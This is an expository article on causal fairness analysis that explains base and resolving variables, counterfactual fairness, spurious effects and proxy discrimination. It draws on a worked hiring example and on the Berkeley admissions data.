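# Base variables and resolving variables in causal fairness analysis

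## Causal graphs and the influence of a sensitive attribute

Causal fairness analysis is a way of judging predictions and decisions about people, such as hiring scores, loan approvals and fraud checks. An analyst draws a diagram of how a sensitive attribute (the characteristic at issue, such as ethnicity or sex) influences other facts about a person and, through them, the prediction. The analyst then decides which of those influences are acceptable. Two labels are important in this second step. A base variable is an observed variable that is independent of the attribute but influences other variables. A resolving variable depends on the attribute, but in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "resolving variable", and *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational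 Inference In Causal Models* (Helwegen, Louizos and Forré, 2020) put both kinds of variable into one diagram.

Such labels are needed when two groups get different predictions and somebody has to say which part of the difference is unfair. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all scored by one vendor's algorithms. They found that 25.87% of the applications from Black candidates went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black candidates, which in US employment law means, roughly, a selection rate well below another group's. This figure shows that there is a gap but not what caused it.

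Austria's public employment service ran into the same difficulty with AMAS, a model for predicting which job seekers would soon find work. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues report in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025) that the model's documentation showed that being a woman or lacking EU citizenship lowered a person's predicted chances. Critics objected that the model reflected historical discrimination in the labour market. But if employers do discriminate, a lower prediction for these groups may also be accurate. It could even help them, since the service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling chances, though it would send those with the lowest chances to outside providers. To go further, we need a picture of what causes the difference between groups.

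### Graphs, equations and paths

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. For example, a company might use a model to score job applicants. The sensitive attribute A is 1 for locally born applicants and 0 for those with a migrant background. B is the strength of the local job market, X is the applicant's record of unbroken employment, R is the score on a job test, and Y is the model's hiring score. This graph closely resembles one in Helwegen and colleagues but omits their hidden background variable. The numbers below are invented.

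A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and an independent noise term:

$$X = 2A + B + U_X$$

$$R = 2A + 0.75X + U_R$$

$$Y = A + X + 2R + B + U_Y$$

The noise terms U stand for everything about an applicant that the graph leaves out, such as an illness that interrupted a job or a bad night before the test. The equations run only from cause to effect, so coaching that raises an applicant's test score will raise the hiring score without changing the employment record.

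This graph illustrates most of the remaining terms. A directed path is a chain of arrows pointing the same way, like A → X → R → Y. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it along a directed path, so the test score is a descendant of A, but the job market is not. A mediator, such as the employment record, lies on a directed path from the attribute to the outcome. A confounder influences two other variables and so makes them move together. For example, a strong job market gives people steadier employment and also raises their hiring scores. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and cuts the arrows into it. If the company gave every applicant a test score of 8, migrant background would no longer influence R, but R would still influence Y.

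In a linear model, one can calculate the total effect of A on Y by multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from A to Y and adding the products. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, derives this rule from path-tracing methods of the 1920s.

| Directed path | Product of coefficients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 | 1 |
| A → X → Y | 2 × 1 | 2 |
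| A → R → Y | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| A → X → R → Y | 2 × 0.75 × 2 | 3 |

The total is 10 points, the same as the average gap in scores between the two groups, because nothing in the graph influences A and so no confounder ties it to the score. The two rarely match in real data, where part of the raw gap may be a spurious effect, an association between attribute and outcome that doesn't come from the attribute's own influence. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the raw gap as the common starting point of fairness inquiries and divides it into direct, indirect and spurious parts. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies a similar division to Adult, a widely used income dataset. Women in the dataset are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and if the assumed graph is right, about 16 of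 those points are a direct effect of gender.

This simplicity depends on linearity, which implies that the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same 10 points. Pearl notes that this may rule out populations whose members respond very differently. If the company's model gave the job test more weight for locally born applicants, the effect of background would vary with the person's test score, so one number could not describe it.

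In the example, comparing applicants from the two groups who have the same job market, employment record and test score gives the direct effect, because the noise terms are independent. But suppose that motivation, which nobody records, improves both the employment record and the hiring score. An applicant with a migrant background and a record of 5 reached it without the 2 points that local birth adds, and is therefore likely to be more motivated than a locally born applicant with the same record. The extra motivation raises the first applicant's hiring score, so the comparison understates the direct effect. Pearl calls this the mediation fallacy. It comes from reading "hold X constant" as "compare people who happen to share a value of X", when the phrase ought to mean an intervention on X.

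### What would have happened to this person

An intervention shows an attribute's effect across a population, but a complaint of discrimination is usually about one person. It raises a counterfactual question, such as whether this applicant would have scored higher with a different background. To answer it with a structural causal model, the analyst uses what is known about the applicant to infer their noise terms (abduction), changes the attribute (action), and recomputes everything downstream of it (prediction).

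In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) give a small example based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for people of local nationality, plus noise. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9, so his noise term is 0.2. If his nationality were changed to immigrant and his noise term stayed the same, his income would be 0.7. On this test, the fraud model treats Bob fairly if it gives about the same prediction for an immigrant with an income of 0.7 as for the actual Bob.

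The hiring example has more variables to recompute. An applicant with a migrant background (A = 0) has a job market of 3, an employment record of 5, a test score of 4.75 and a hiring score of 18. The equations fix the noise terms at 2 for the employment record, 1 for the test and 0.5 for the hiring score. If A is changed to 1 and the noise terms stay the same, the employment record becomes 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, the test score becomes 2 + 5.25 + 1 = 8.25, and the hiring score becomes 1 + 7 + 16.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 28. The applicant would have scored 10 points more, which again equals the path total.

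A cruder test would flip only the entry for background in the applicant's file. The hiring score would then rise from 18 to 19. This test captures the effect of the direct arrow but misses the other 9 points, because it keeps the employment record and test result fixed, as if someone born locally would have had the same ones.

With complete information, the analyst can calculate the noise terms exactly. Information is often incomplete, so *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a probability distribution over the noise, updated with whatever the analyst knows about the person.

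### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed many formal criteria of fairness, and four recur in this literature. In the formulas below, Y is the actual outcome (for example, whether the person repays the loan) and Ŷ is the prediction of it. Each is either 1 or 0. The hiring example has only one score, Y, which serves as the prediction.

Statistical parity requires that both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate:

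$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same actual outcome, so that the two groups have the same share of true positives and the same share of false positives:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Predictive parity turns the condition round. A favourable prediction must be right equally often in both groups, and the same must hold for unfavourable ones:

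$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=\hat{y}, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=\hat{y}, A=1), \quad \hat{y} \in \{0,1\}$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds because they thought statistical parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy statistical parity by choosing qualified borrowers from one group and unqualified borrowers from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. If the groups default at different rates, statistical parity also rules out a perfect prediction, which equalised odds always allows. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the outcome Y records. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Equalising error rates measured against those records would leave the effect of the policing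 in place.

Equalised odds and predictive parity also conflict, because no imperfect predictor can satisfy both when the two groups have different rates of the actual outcome. This conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS's false positive rates differed between groups, while other researchers found that it met predictive parity (Carey and Wu, 2022, *The Fairness Field Guide*).

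All three criteria depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, that is, on how often each combination of their values occurs. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. They chose one deliberately, because outsiders often cannot inspect a scoring formula or the data behind it, and because going further requires assumptions about particular features, which they preferred not to make. The drawback, as Kilbertus and colleagues stress, is that several different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.

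In each of two hypothetical towns, half the applicants are locally born. In the first, the scoring model uses birthplace directly and gives a high score to 80% of locally born applicants and 20% of the rest. In the second, the model uses only the region the applicant's parents came from, which also influences whether the applicant was born locally. Half the parents come from the favoured region, birthplace matches region in 90% of cases, and the score independently matches region in 87.5%. Score and birthplace therefore also agree in 80% of cases in the second town (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125). If every applicant in both towns has an independent 50% chance of performing well in the job, every probability in the three formulas is the same in both towns. However, changing an applicant's birthplace changes the chance of a high score only in the first town.

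Counterfactual fairness, the fourth criterion, separates the two towns. It requires that a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. With W for the person's other observed characteristics and a subscript for an intervention on A, Kusner and colleagues write it as

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid W=w, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid W=w, A=a)$$

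for every value y and every alternative a′. Both sides concern the same person, with the same evidence about their noise terms U; only the attribute differs. The first town fails and the second passes. Kusner and colleagues would probably not let the second town off so lightly. They hold that if race is a sensitive attribute and the mother's race influences it, then the mother's race belongs among the sensitive attributes too, and one could argue the same about parental region. The verdict then changes although the data have not.

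A model can violate counterfactual fairness even if it never receives the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A model that uses only colour overcharges them. A linear model that receives both colour and race is fair in this case because it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving the part that reflects aggressiveness.

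The hiring score fails counterfactual fairness because the applicant who scored 18 would have scored 28 had their sensitive attribute been different. Under this criterion, the full 10-point difference is unfair, whichever causal paths produced it. An employer might reply that the points that pass through the job test are legitimate because the test measures whether people can do the work. A critic might answer that the test repeats the disadvantage already present in the employment record. Analysts can measure the influence along chosen paths only, called a path-specific effect, but the calculation doesn't determine which paths to choose. That choice depends on how they label B, X and R, so how much of the 10-point difference counts as unfair depends on those labels too.

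## Base variables: what the attribute does not influence

The local job market is the base variable in the hiring example because it is independent of migrant background but influences the employment record and the hiring score. Helwegen and colleagues use the label only when the analyst knows that a variable is independent of the attribute. A model may use base variables freely, even under counterfactual fairness, which allows the attribute no influence. If an analyst mistakenly gives this label to a variable that the attribute does influence, the analysis leaves out that influence.

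### Three graphs

Helwegen and colleagues propose three graphs, each of which adds one kind of variable. In all three, nothing influences the attribute, and hidden background factors, written H here, cover everything relevant about a person that is missing from the data, except the attribute itself. In hiring, motivation would be an example of such a factor.

| Graph | Variables it introduces | What influences them | What they influence |
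|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest graph | Covariates X | A, H | Y |
| With base variables | Base variables B | Nothing in the graph | X, Y |
| With resolving variables | Resolving variables R | A, H, B, X | Y |

In the simplest graph, the attribute may influence every recorded fact about a person. Helwegen and colleagues call this the most conservative choice, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one. If the company drew an arrow from migrant background to the job market but no such influence existed, it would estimate an effect close to zero and lose only a little precision. Leaving out an arrow for a real influence would bias the results. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) likewise write in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. Calling B a base variable removes the arrow from A to B, so it is a claim about the world that needs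 support.

Helwegen and colleagues place resolving variables between X and Y because these variables are often closely related to the outcome, for example earlier records of it.

### Why a prediction from base variables is counterfactually fair

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that do not descend from the attribute. Their proof is that changing the attribute in a counterfactual can affect only its descendants, so every other variable keeps its value, and so does any prediction that uses only those other variables.

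In the hiring example, substituting the equations into one another gives

$$Y = 10A + 3.5B + 2.5U_X + 2U_R + U_Y$$

The company could make its score counterfactually fair by dropping the first term. The applicant with a job market of 3 and noise terms of 2, 1 and 0.5 would then score 10.5 + 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 18, and would still score 18 if born locally. Under the original score, the same applicant would score 18, but 28 if born locally.

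Nobody records the noise terms, so the company has to work them out, for instance from U_X = X − 2A − B. It therefore needs the right coefficients and must know an applicant's background to remove its influence. Kusner and colleagues average over the probable values of the background factors, while Helwegen and colleagues train a neural network to infer them from each person's record. In both cases the guarantee depends on how accurate the inference is. If an inferred "motivation" factor still partly encodes migrant background, a prediction based on it will too.

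### Independence, influence and common causes

The proof requires that the inputs not be descendants of the attribute, whereas a base variable is defined as independent of the attribute. This difference hardly matters in the three graphs above, because nothing influences A and A shares no hidden cause with any other variable. A variable can therefore be associated with A only if a directed path leads from A to it. In other graphs, a variable can have either property without the other.

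A variable can descend from the attribute and still be independent of it. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that gives applicants a test on which men and women do equally well. It hires men with high scores, women with low scores, and half of everyone else at random. Men and women each have a 75% chance of being hired, so the decision is independent of gender. But gender still influences the decision, because a woman with a high score would certainly have been hired if she were a man. Gender's effects on high and low scorers cancel exactly. Causal researchers often assume that this doesn't happen, an assumption they call faithfulness.

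A variable can also be associated with the attribute without being influenced by it. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model allows for this. It sorts all variables into four groups: the attribute, the outcome, the mediators, and a set Z of confounders. The attribute does not influence the confounders, but the two may share hidden causes, which a two-headed arrow represents. In their graph for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Z contains age and gender, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The analyst doesn't have to decide how the variables within a group influence one another, which may explain the model's appeal. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) both adopt it.

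The distinction also lies behind a dispute about predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) equates counterfactual fairness with statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that the two coincide only under narrow causal assumptions. A model that uses only base variables satisfies both, since its predictions are independent of the attribute and not influenced by it. If the model also uses age, and one ethnic group is older, it remains counterfactually fair but may favour one group. The company that rewards women for low scores achieves parity but not counterfactual fairness. According to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), a closely related version of parity, which compares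 people who share the same legitimate characteristics, matches counterfactual fairness only if no open path connects the attribute with the part of the inputs that the attribute does not cause.

Several variables that look like good candidates for the base label turn out not to qualify:

| Variable | Independent of the attribute? | Descendant of it? | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
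| Job market (hiring equations) | Yes | No | None |
| Age | Not in the Dutch welfare data | No | Probably the history of migration |
| Neighbourhood of birth | Rarely | No | Family history |
| Current postcode | Rarely | Often | Barriers to housing |
| Mother's ethnicity | No | No | It influences the attribute |

Helwegen and colleagues first treated age as a base variable in their study of Dutch welfare records, then moved it to the ordinary covariates because it was not independent of ethnicity. This was consistent with their graph, in which anything associated with the attribute must be a descendant of it. But a different ethnicity would not have changed anyone's year of birth. A more likely explanation for the association is that people of particular ages arrived from particular countries at particular times, which would make age a confounder, as it is in the COMPAS graph.

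Papers disagree on whether postcode is a base variable. Plečko and Bareinboim list it among the variables that the attribute does not influence, as does *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, where people live depends on their race because of historically segregated housing. Both can be right, because a person's postcode can change over their lifetime. Their race did not influence which neighbourhood they were born into, but it may have affected which landlords would accept them at 30. A dataset that records only the current postcode does not distinguish people who still live where they were born from people who moved later.

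A mother's ethnicity does not descend from her child's ethnicity, so the proof would allow a model to use it, although the result would plainly be objectionable. Kusner and colleagues would count it as part of the sensitive attribute, as they do the mother's race, and Helwegen and colleagues follow them. This remedy doesn't suit every attribute. If the rule is that prior convictions must not influence hiring, then convictions are the attribute, and some of their causes may not be sensitive. Helwegen and colleagues accept that such cases need a different graph.

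### Whether a spurious effect is unfair

Confounders such as age produce spurious effects. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines the spurious effect as

$$SE = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0}=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0}=1 \mid A=0)$$

Both terms set everyone's attribute to 0, so the attribute's own influence cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from other ways the people in the two groups differ, such as age or place of birth.

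Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe two opposite ways of treating this remainder. Causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, permit it because they examine only directed paths from the attribute. They rest on the view that discrimination means faring worse because of one's race or sex. If a court's tool rates young defendants as riskier and one racial group is younger, a young member of that group would have received the same rating if they were of a different race.

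Researchers who study health disparities, on the other hand, include these effects. In Mitchell and colleagues' graph, a complex historical process produces both a person's race and the wealth of the family they are born into. Family wealth then affects education and hiring. The child's race did not make the parents poor, but someone who cares about the inequality left by this history has little reason to exclude the effects of family wealth.

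Plečko and Bareinboim reach a similar position from US law. They hold that the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group, extends to spurious effects. Their step-by-step procedure, the Fairness Cookbook, treats a spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact unless the confounders belong to the business necessity set, which a decision-maker may use even though it carries group differences. They apply the procedure to 2018 census data on US government employees, where men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect of gender was about $9,980 and the indirect effect about $5,126. The spurious effect, through age, race and nationality, was about $1,675 in size, and the analyst in the example simply decides that it is not discriminatory.

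Treating all confounders the same way may also be too crude. In the COMPAS data, non-White defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be rated high-risk, and about 4.3 of those points were spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows the tool to use age but not gender. The 4.3 points then have to be divided between age and gender.

The case for excluding spurious effects is most convincing when the common cause is innocent, as the age structure of a population may be. It is much weaker for inherited poverty, where the effect counts as spurious partly because the graph starts with the person's own birth. If the sensitive attribute includes the mother's race, as Kusner and colleagues recommend, then the path from her race through the housing she could get to her child's neighbourhood is a directed path. This change in the attribute's definition is enough to move the same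 part of the disparity from the spurious effect to the causal one.

### What a wrong label hides

Suppose that landlords in prosperous towns turn away people with a migrant background, so that being born locally raises the job market B by 1. The hiring graph then has three more directed paths:

| Directed path | Product of coefficients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → Y | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| A → B → X → Y | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
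| A → B → X → R → Y | 1 × 1 × 0.75 × 2 | 1.5 |

The total effect of background is now 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 points. An analyst who still treats B as a base variable finds only 10 and misses about a quarter of the effect.

This analyst would calculate that the applicant who scored 18 would have scored 28 if born locally. Their job market would actually have been 4 instead of 3, their employment record 8, their test score 9 and their hiring score 31.5. The supposedly fair score, which drops the term 10A, would have risen from 18 to 21.5. The company would have certified this score as counterfactually fair even though the landlords' discrimination still lowered it by 3.5 points.

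An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the landlords are blameless, but families who reached the country early were more likely both to have children there and to settle in prosperous towns. Locally born applicants again have job markets 1 point stronger on average, and the raw gap in scores is again 13.5, but now the total effect is 10 and the other 3.5 points are spurious. An analyst who treats the job market as an ordinary covariate, influenced by background, will report a total effect of 13.5. So the simplest graph is conservative only if the attribute shares no hidden causes with the covariates. Moving age to the covariates carries the same risk, because the model may then treat an age difference between ethnic groups as an effect of ethnicity.

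Labeling a single variable as a confounder can change the conclusion of a fairness analysis. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* found a direct effect of about 16 points in the Adult income data when it used education as the confounder. A second analysis in the same paper replaces education with native country and "relationship", a person's role in their household, and adds occupation as a mediator. In that analysis, 97% of the gap between men and women is spurious, almost all of it through relationship, and the paper concludes that there is no substantial discrimination. But the values of relationship include "husband" and "wife", so changing a married person's gender would in most cases change the value. Relationship therefore looks like a descendant of gender, and calling it a confounder removes its contribution from the total effect by assumption.

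### Why a test of independence cannot settle the label

Testing whether a candidate base variable is independent of the attribute is not enough to decide whether the attribute influences it. The test can detect an association but can't show its cause. For example, the landlord and early-arrival stories both produce the same 1-point difference in job markets. The result also depends on who is in the dataset.

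Suppose the company runs the test on its personnel files, which contain only people it hired. Among applicants with a migrant background, it hires 10% of those from weak job markets and 40% of those from strong ones. For locally born applicants, the rates are 40% and 80%. Half of each group lives in a strong job market, so migrant background and job market strength are independent among applicants. Out of 200 applicants with a migrant background, the company hires 10 from weak markets and 40 from strong ones, so 80% of these hires come from strong markets. Out of 200 locally born applicants, it hires 40 from weak markets and 80 from strong ones, so 67% come from strong markets. The personnel files therefore show a dependence that does not exist among applicants. It arises because the hiring rate for applicants with a migrant background is four times as high in strong markets as in weak ones,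 but only twice as high for locally born applicants.

Selection can also hide a real dependence. If the hiring rates stay the same but landlords discriminate, two thirds of locally born applicants might live in strong markets, compared with only half of the others. Out of 300 locally born applicants, the company would then hire 40 from weak markets and 160 from strong ones. The share of hires from strong markets would be 80% in both groups, so the job market would pass the test and be labeled a base variable, even though background influences it.

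Samples like this are common. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a lender can observe repayment only on the loans it granted, and a court can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants it released. Helwegen and colleagues' welfare sample contains equal numbers of convicted and non-convicted people, which is a milder form of selection by outcome. The association they found between age and ethnicity might therefore be weaker or stronger among welfare recipients in general.

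A causal model can fit a dataset of selected people well and still give wrong counterfactuals, even when nature assigns the sensitive attribute almost at random. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) considers sex at birth, which in the whole population resembles the assignment in a large randomised trial. The counterfactuals can be wrong even if the true noise terms are independent and the sensitive attributes include all of their own causes. To rule this out, the selection process must itself satisfy a condition similar to counterfactual fairness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a partial remedy for fairness measures, in which the analyst states what share of people the sample left out and calculates how much this could change the measure.

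Plečko and Bareinboim also consider the case where selection, rather than a hidden common cause, links the attribute to the confounders. The formulas for the direct, indirect and remaining parts of the gap are the same in both cases, but the meaning of the remaining part changes from a spurious effect in the population to a product of how people entered the dataset. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs facts from outside the data, such as when each variable took its value and how each person's record entered the file.

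## Resolving variables: influence accepted as fair

Unlike a base variable, a resolving variable is influenced by the attribute, so someone has to argue that this influence is acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants but 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants.

### The Berkeley admissions

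The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined these decisions in 1975. Within departments, they found, the admission rates of men and women did not differ significantly. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications:

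| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The six departments together admitted men far more often than women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

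The gap that remains after adjusting for department depends on how we weight the departments. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get an admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. Most of the women's advantage comes from department A, which few women chose. If we instead weight each department by its number of female applicants, both rates are about 30%.

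Weighting each department's admission gap by the share of women who applied there answers the question Judea Pearl asks about Berkeley. In his graph, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. He imagines that every woman keeps her choice of department but changes the sex on her application form. Any change in admissions would then be a direct effect of sex, and in these six departments it would be close to zero. That average can still conceal unequal treatment, because departments C and E admitted women at lower rates than men, and department A's higher admission rate for women roughly offsets this. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues stress in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) that a direct effect of zero does not show that each department decided fairly.

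They also revive an old objection by the statistician William Kruskal, who pointed out to Bickel that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the decision. Comparing men and women within a department would then be misleading, for the same reason that hidden motivation spoiled the comparison in the hiring example. Bhadane and colleagues therefore devised a test that allows for such hidden causes. With D for the department and Y for the decision, data from a process without a direct arrow from sex to admission must satisfy

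$$\max_{d} \sum_{y} \max_{a} P(D=d, Y=y \mid A=a) \le 1$$

If the data violate this inequality, and if sex shares no hidden cause with the other two variables, then the direct arrow must exist. If the data satisfy it, they fit some models with the arrow and some without it. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million distributions compatible with the figures for the six departments, and every one satisfied the inequality. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

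I would not read much about Berkeley into this result, since the test could hardly have come out differently.

 

The left-hand side cannot exceed the share of men applying to a department plus the share of women applying to it. That sum is largest for department C, which received 12% of the men and 32% of the women, for a total of only 0.44. Even if department C had admitted every man and no woman, the data would still have passed the test.

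### Which paths count as unfair

Suppose that analysts could agree on the size of every effect at Berkeley. They would still have to decide whether influence through the choice of department counts against the university. The label "resolving variable" records that decision. Kilbertus and colleagues use it to define unresolved discrimination, which a variable V exhibits if two conditions hold:

- V is not itself a resolving variable.
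- At least one directed path from the attribute to V has no resolving variable along the way.

If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow from sex to admission can make the Berkeley decisions discriminatory. Kilbertus (2021) acknowledges in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that this is a substantial moral claim, because a department may have been hostile to women in the first place. In his easier example, an employer may not reject people for their country of origin but may require certain language skills, although origin influences those skills.

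If no variable is resolving, no directed path from the attribute to the prediction is acceptable. This is a causal counterpart of statistical parity, except that it allows spurious effects. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the attribute may influence the prediction only through that outcome, which is a causal counterpart of equalised odds. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, in general, one cannot determine from the joint distribution of the data whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

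This approach follows what they call the sceptical viewpoint, in which every influence of the attribute is suspect until someone justifies it. They contrast it with a benevolent viewpoint, in which every influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy variable. A proxy is a descendant of the attribute, such as a person's name or home language, that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction.

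In the hiring example, migrant background influences the score by 10 points in total: 1 directly, 2 through the employment record X, 4 through the job test R, and 3 through the record and then the test. The unfair part depends on both the labels and the viewpoint:

| Variables with a label | Unfair points if they are resolving (sceptical) | Unfair points if they are proxies (benevolent) |
|---|---|---|
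| None | 10 | 0 |
| Employment record | 5 | 5 |
| Job test | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 1 | 9 |

The viewpoint matters most when no variables are labelled, because the sceptic then objects to all 10 points and the benevolent analyst to none. The table also shows that labelling the job test as resolving makes the 3 points that pass through the employment record and then the test acceptable, but not the 2 points that go straight from the record to the score. If both variables are proxies, the direct point is still allowed because it passes through neither. An analyst who finds that absurd can count the attribute itself as a proxy.

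Separating proxies from legitimate qualifications is useful in audits. *PopResume* (2026) tests AI systems that screen résumés and estimates these two kinds of influence separately. In one pattern it reports, the demographic attribute's direct effect and its effect through qualifications are both close to zero, but the attribute still affects scores through names and addresses. An auditor who lumped all the indirect influence together could not tell whether a gap came from addresses or from qualifications. In another pattern, opposing influences cancel, so the total effect looks harmless.

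### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

Leaving a proxy out of the model is enough only if the proxy does not influence the model's other inputs. If it does, the model needs to see the proxy in order to cancel its influence. Kilbertus and colleagues define the aim with an intervention. A prediction is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value from outside leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

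$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(P=p)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(P=p'))$$

Suppose the hiring company decides that the employment record is a proxy. One extra point on the record raises the score by 1 directly and by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 through the test. Deleting the record from the formula would remove the 1 but leave the 1.5. The company has to give the record a weight of −1.5, so that the two routes cancel:

$$Y' = A - 1.5X + 2R + B + U_Y = 5A + B + 2U_R + U_Y$$

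The remaining 5 points bypass the employment record. But the record's noise term, U_X, has also disappeared from the score, so someone who kept a job through unusual effort now gets no credit for it. Removing the noise term is reasonable for a name, which has no bearing on the work, but much less reasonable for an employment record. If the company objected only to the influence of migrant background on the record, it could instead subtract 5A from the original score and keep the credit for effort.

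The figure of 0.75 must also be a causal effect. Regressing test results on employment records alone would give too large a number, because local birth raises both.

### Cancelling only the forbidden part

Resolving variables call for a similar calculation, but here it matters whether the model may use the attribute. Suppose the company accepts the employment record as resolving but not the job test, perhaps because the test contains local idioms that have nothing to do with the job. It wants to choose weights for a new score:

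$$S = w_X X + w_R R + w_B B$$

First, the company imagines setting each applicant's employment record from outside, drawing it from the same distribution for both groups. This cuts the arrow from background to the record, so the permitted influence drops out of the calculation. It then substitutes the equation for the test, R = 2A + 0.75X + U_R:

$$S = (w_X + 0.75w_R)X + 2w_R A + w_R U_R + w_B B$$

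With the record fixed, background can affect the score only through the term 2w_R A, so the company must eliminate that term. If the formula may not contain A, the company can do this only by setting w_R to zero, which means dropping the test.

This removes too much, because the test carried 3 points that were permitted because they came through the employment record, as well as 4 forbidden points directly from background. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to the attribute cannot remove unresolved discrimination without also removing permitted influence. The company could make up the 3 points by raising the weight on the employment record from 1 to 2.5, but it could not recover U_R, which reflects how well an applicant did on the test for reasons unrelated to background or employment.

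If the formula may contain A, the company can add a term w_A A and require only that w_A = −2w_R. With the test's original weight of 2, this gives

$$S = -4A + X + 2R + B + U_Y$$

The applicant with a migrant background who scored 18 still scores 18, but would have scored 23 if born locally. The difference is now 5 points instead of 10, and all of it comes through the employment record. Born locally but with the same record of 5, the applicant would still have scored 18. To remove exactly the forbidden influence, a company therefore has to ask about migrant background and deduct points for local birth.

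Dropping the test causes another problem if the company fits the weights to data. Suppose half the applicants are locally born, U_X has a variance of 1, and the company chooses the weights that best reproduce its old scores from the employment record and job market alone. The record then gets a weight of 3.75 instead of 2.5, because it helps to predict who is locally born and so its weight includes some of the forbidden influence in the old scores. Local birth now raises the new score by 7.5 points, although the company meant to permit only 5. There is still no unresolved discrimination by the definition above, because every path runs through a resolving variable.

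Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, give a starker example of this problem. In it, the resolving variable has no influence on the outcome, but a model trained on the original outcomes still uses it and favours one group. They also require that the gap between groups in the predictions not exceed the gap that the resolving variables cause in the outcome. To meet this requirement, they correct the outcomes in the training data as well as the inputs. If the hiring company first subtracts the 5 forbidden points from the old scores of locally born applicants, the fitted weight falls to 2.5 and the gap to 5.

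### Adapting the data with fairadapt

Plečko and Meinshausen built this correction into a software package, fairadapt, which does not need linear equations. It changes the data as if everyone had the baseline value of the attribute, but leaves resolving variables unchanged. Users can then train any prediction method on the adapted data.

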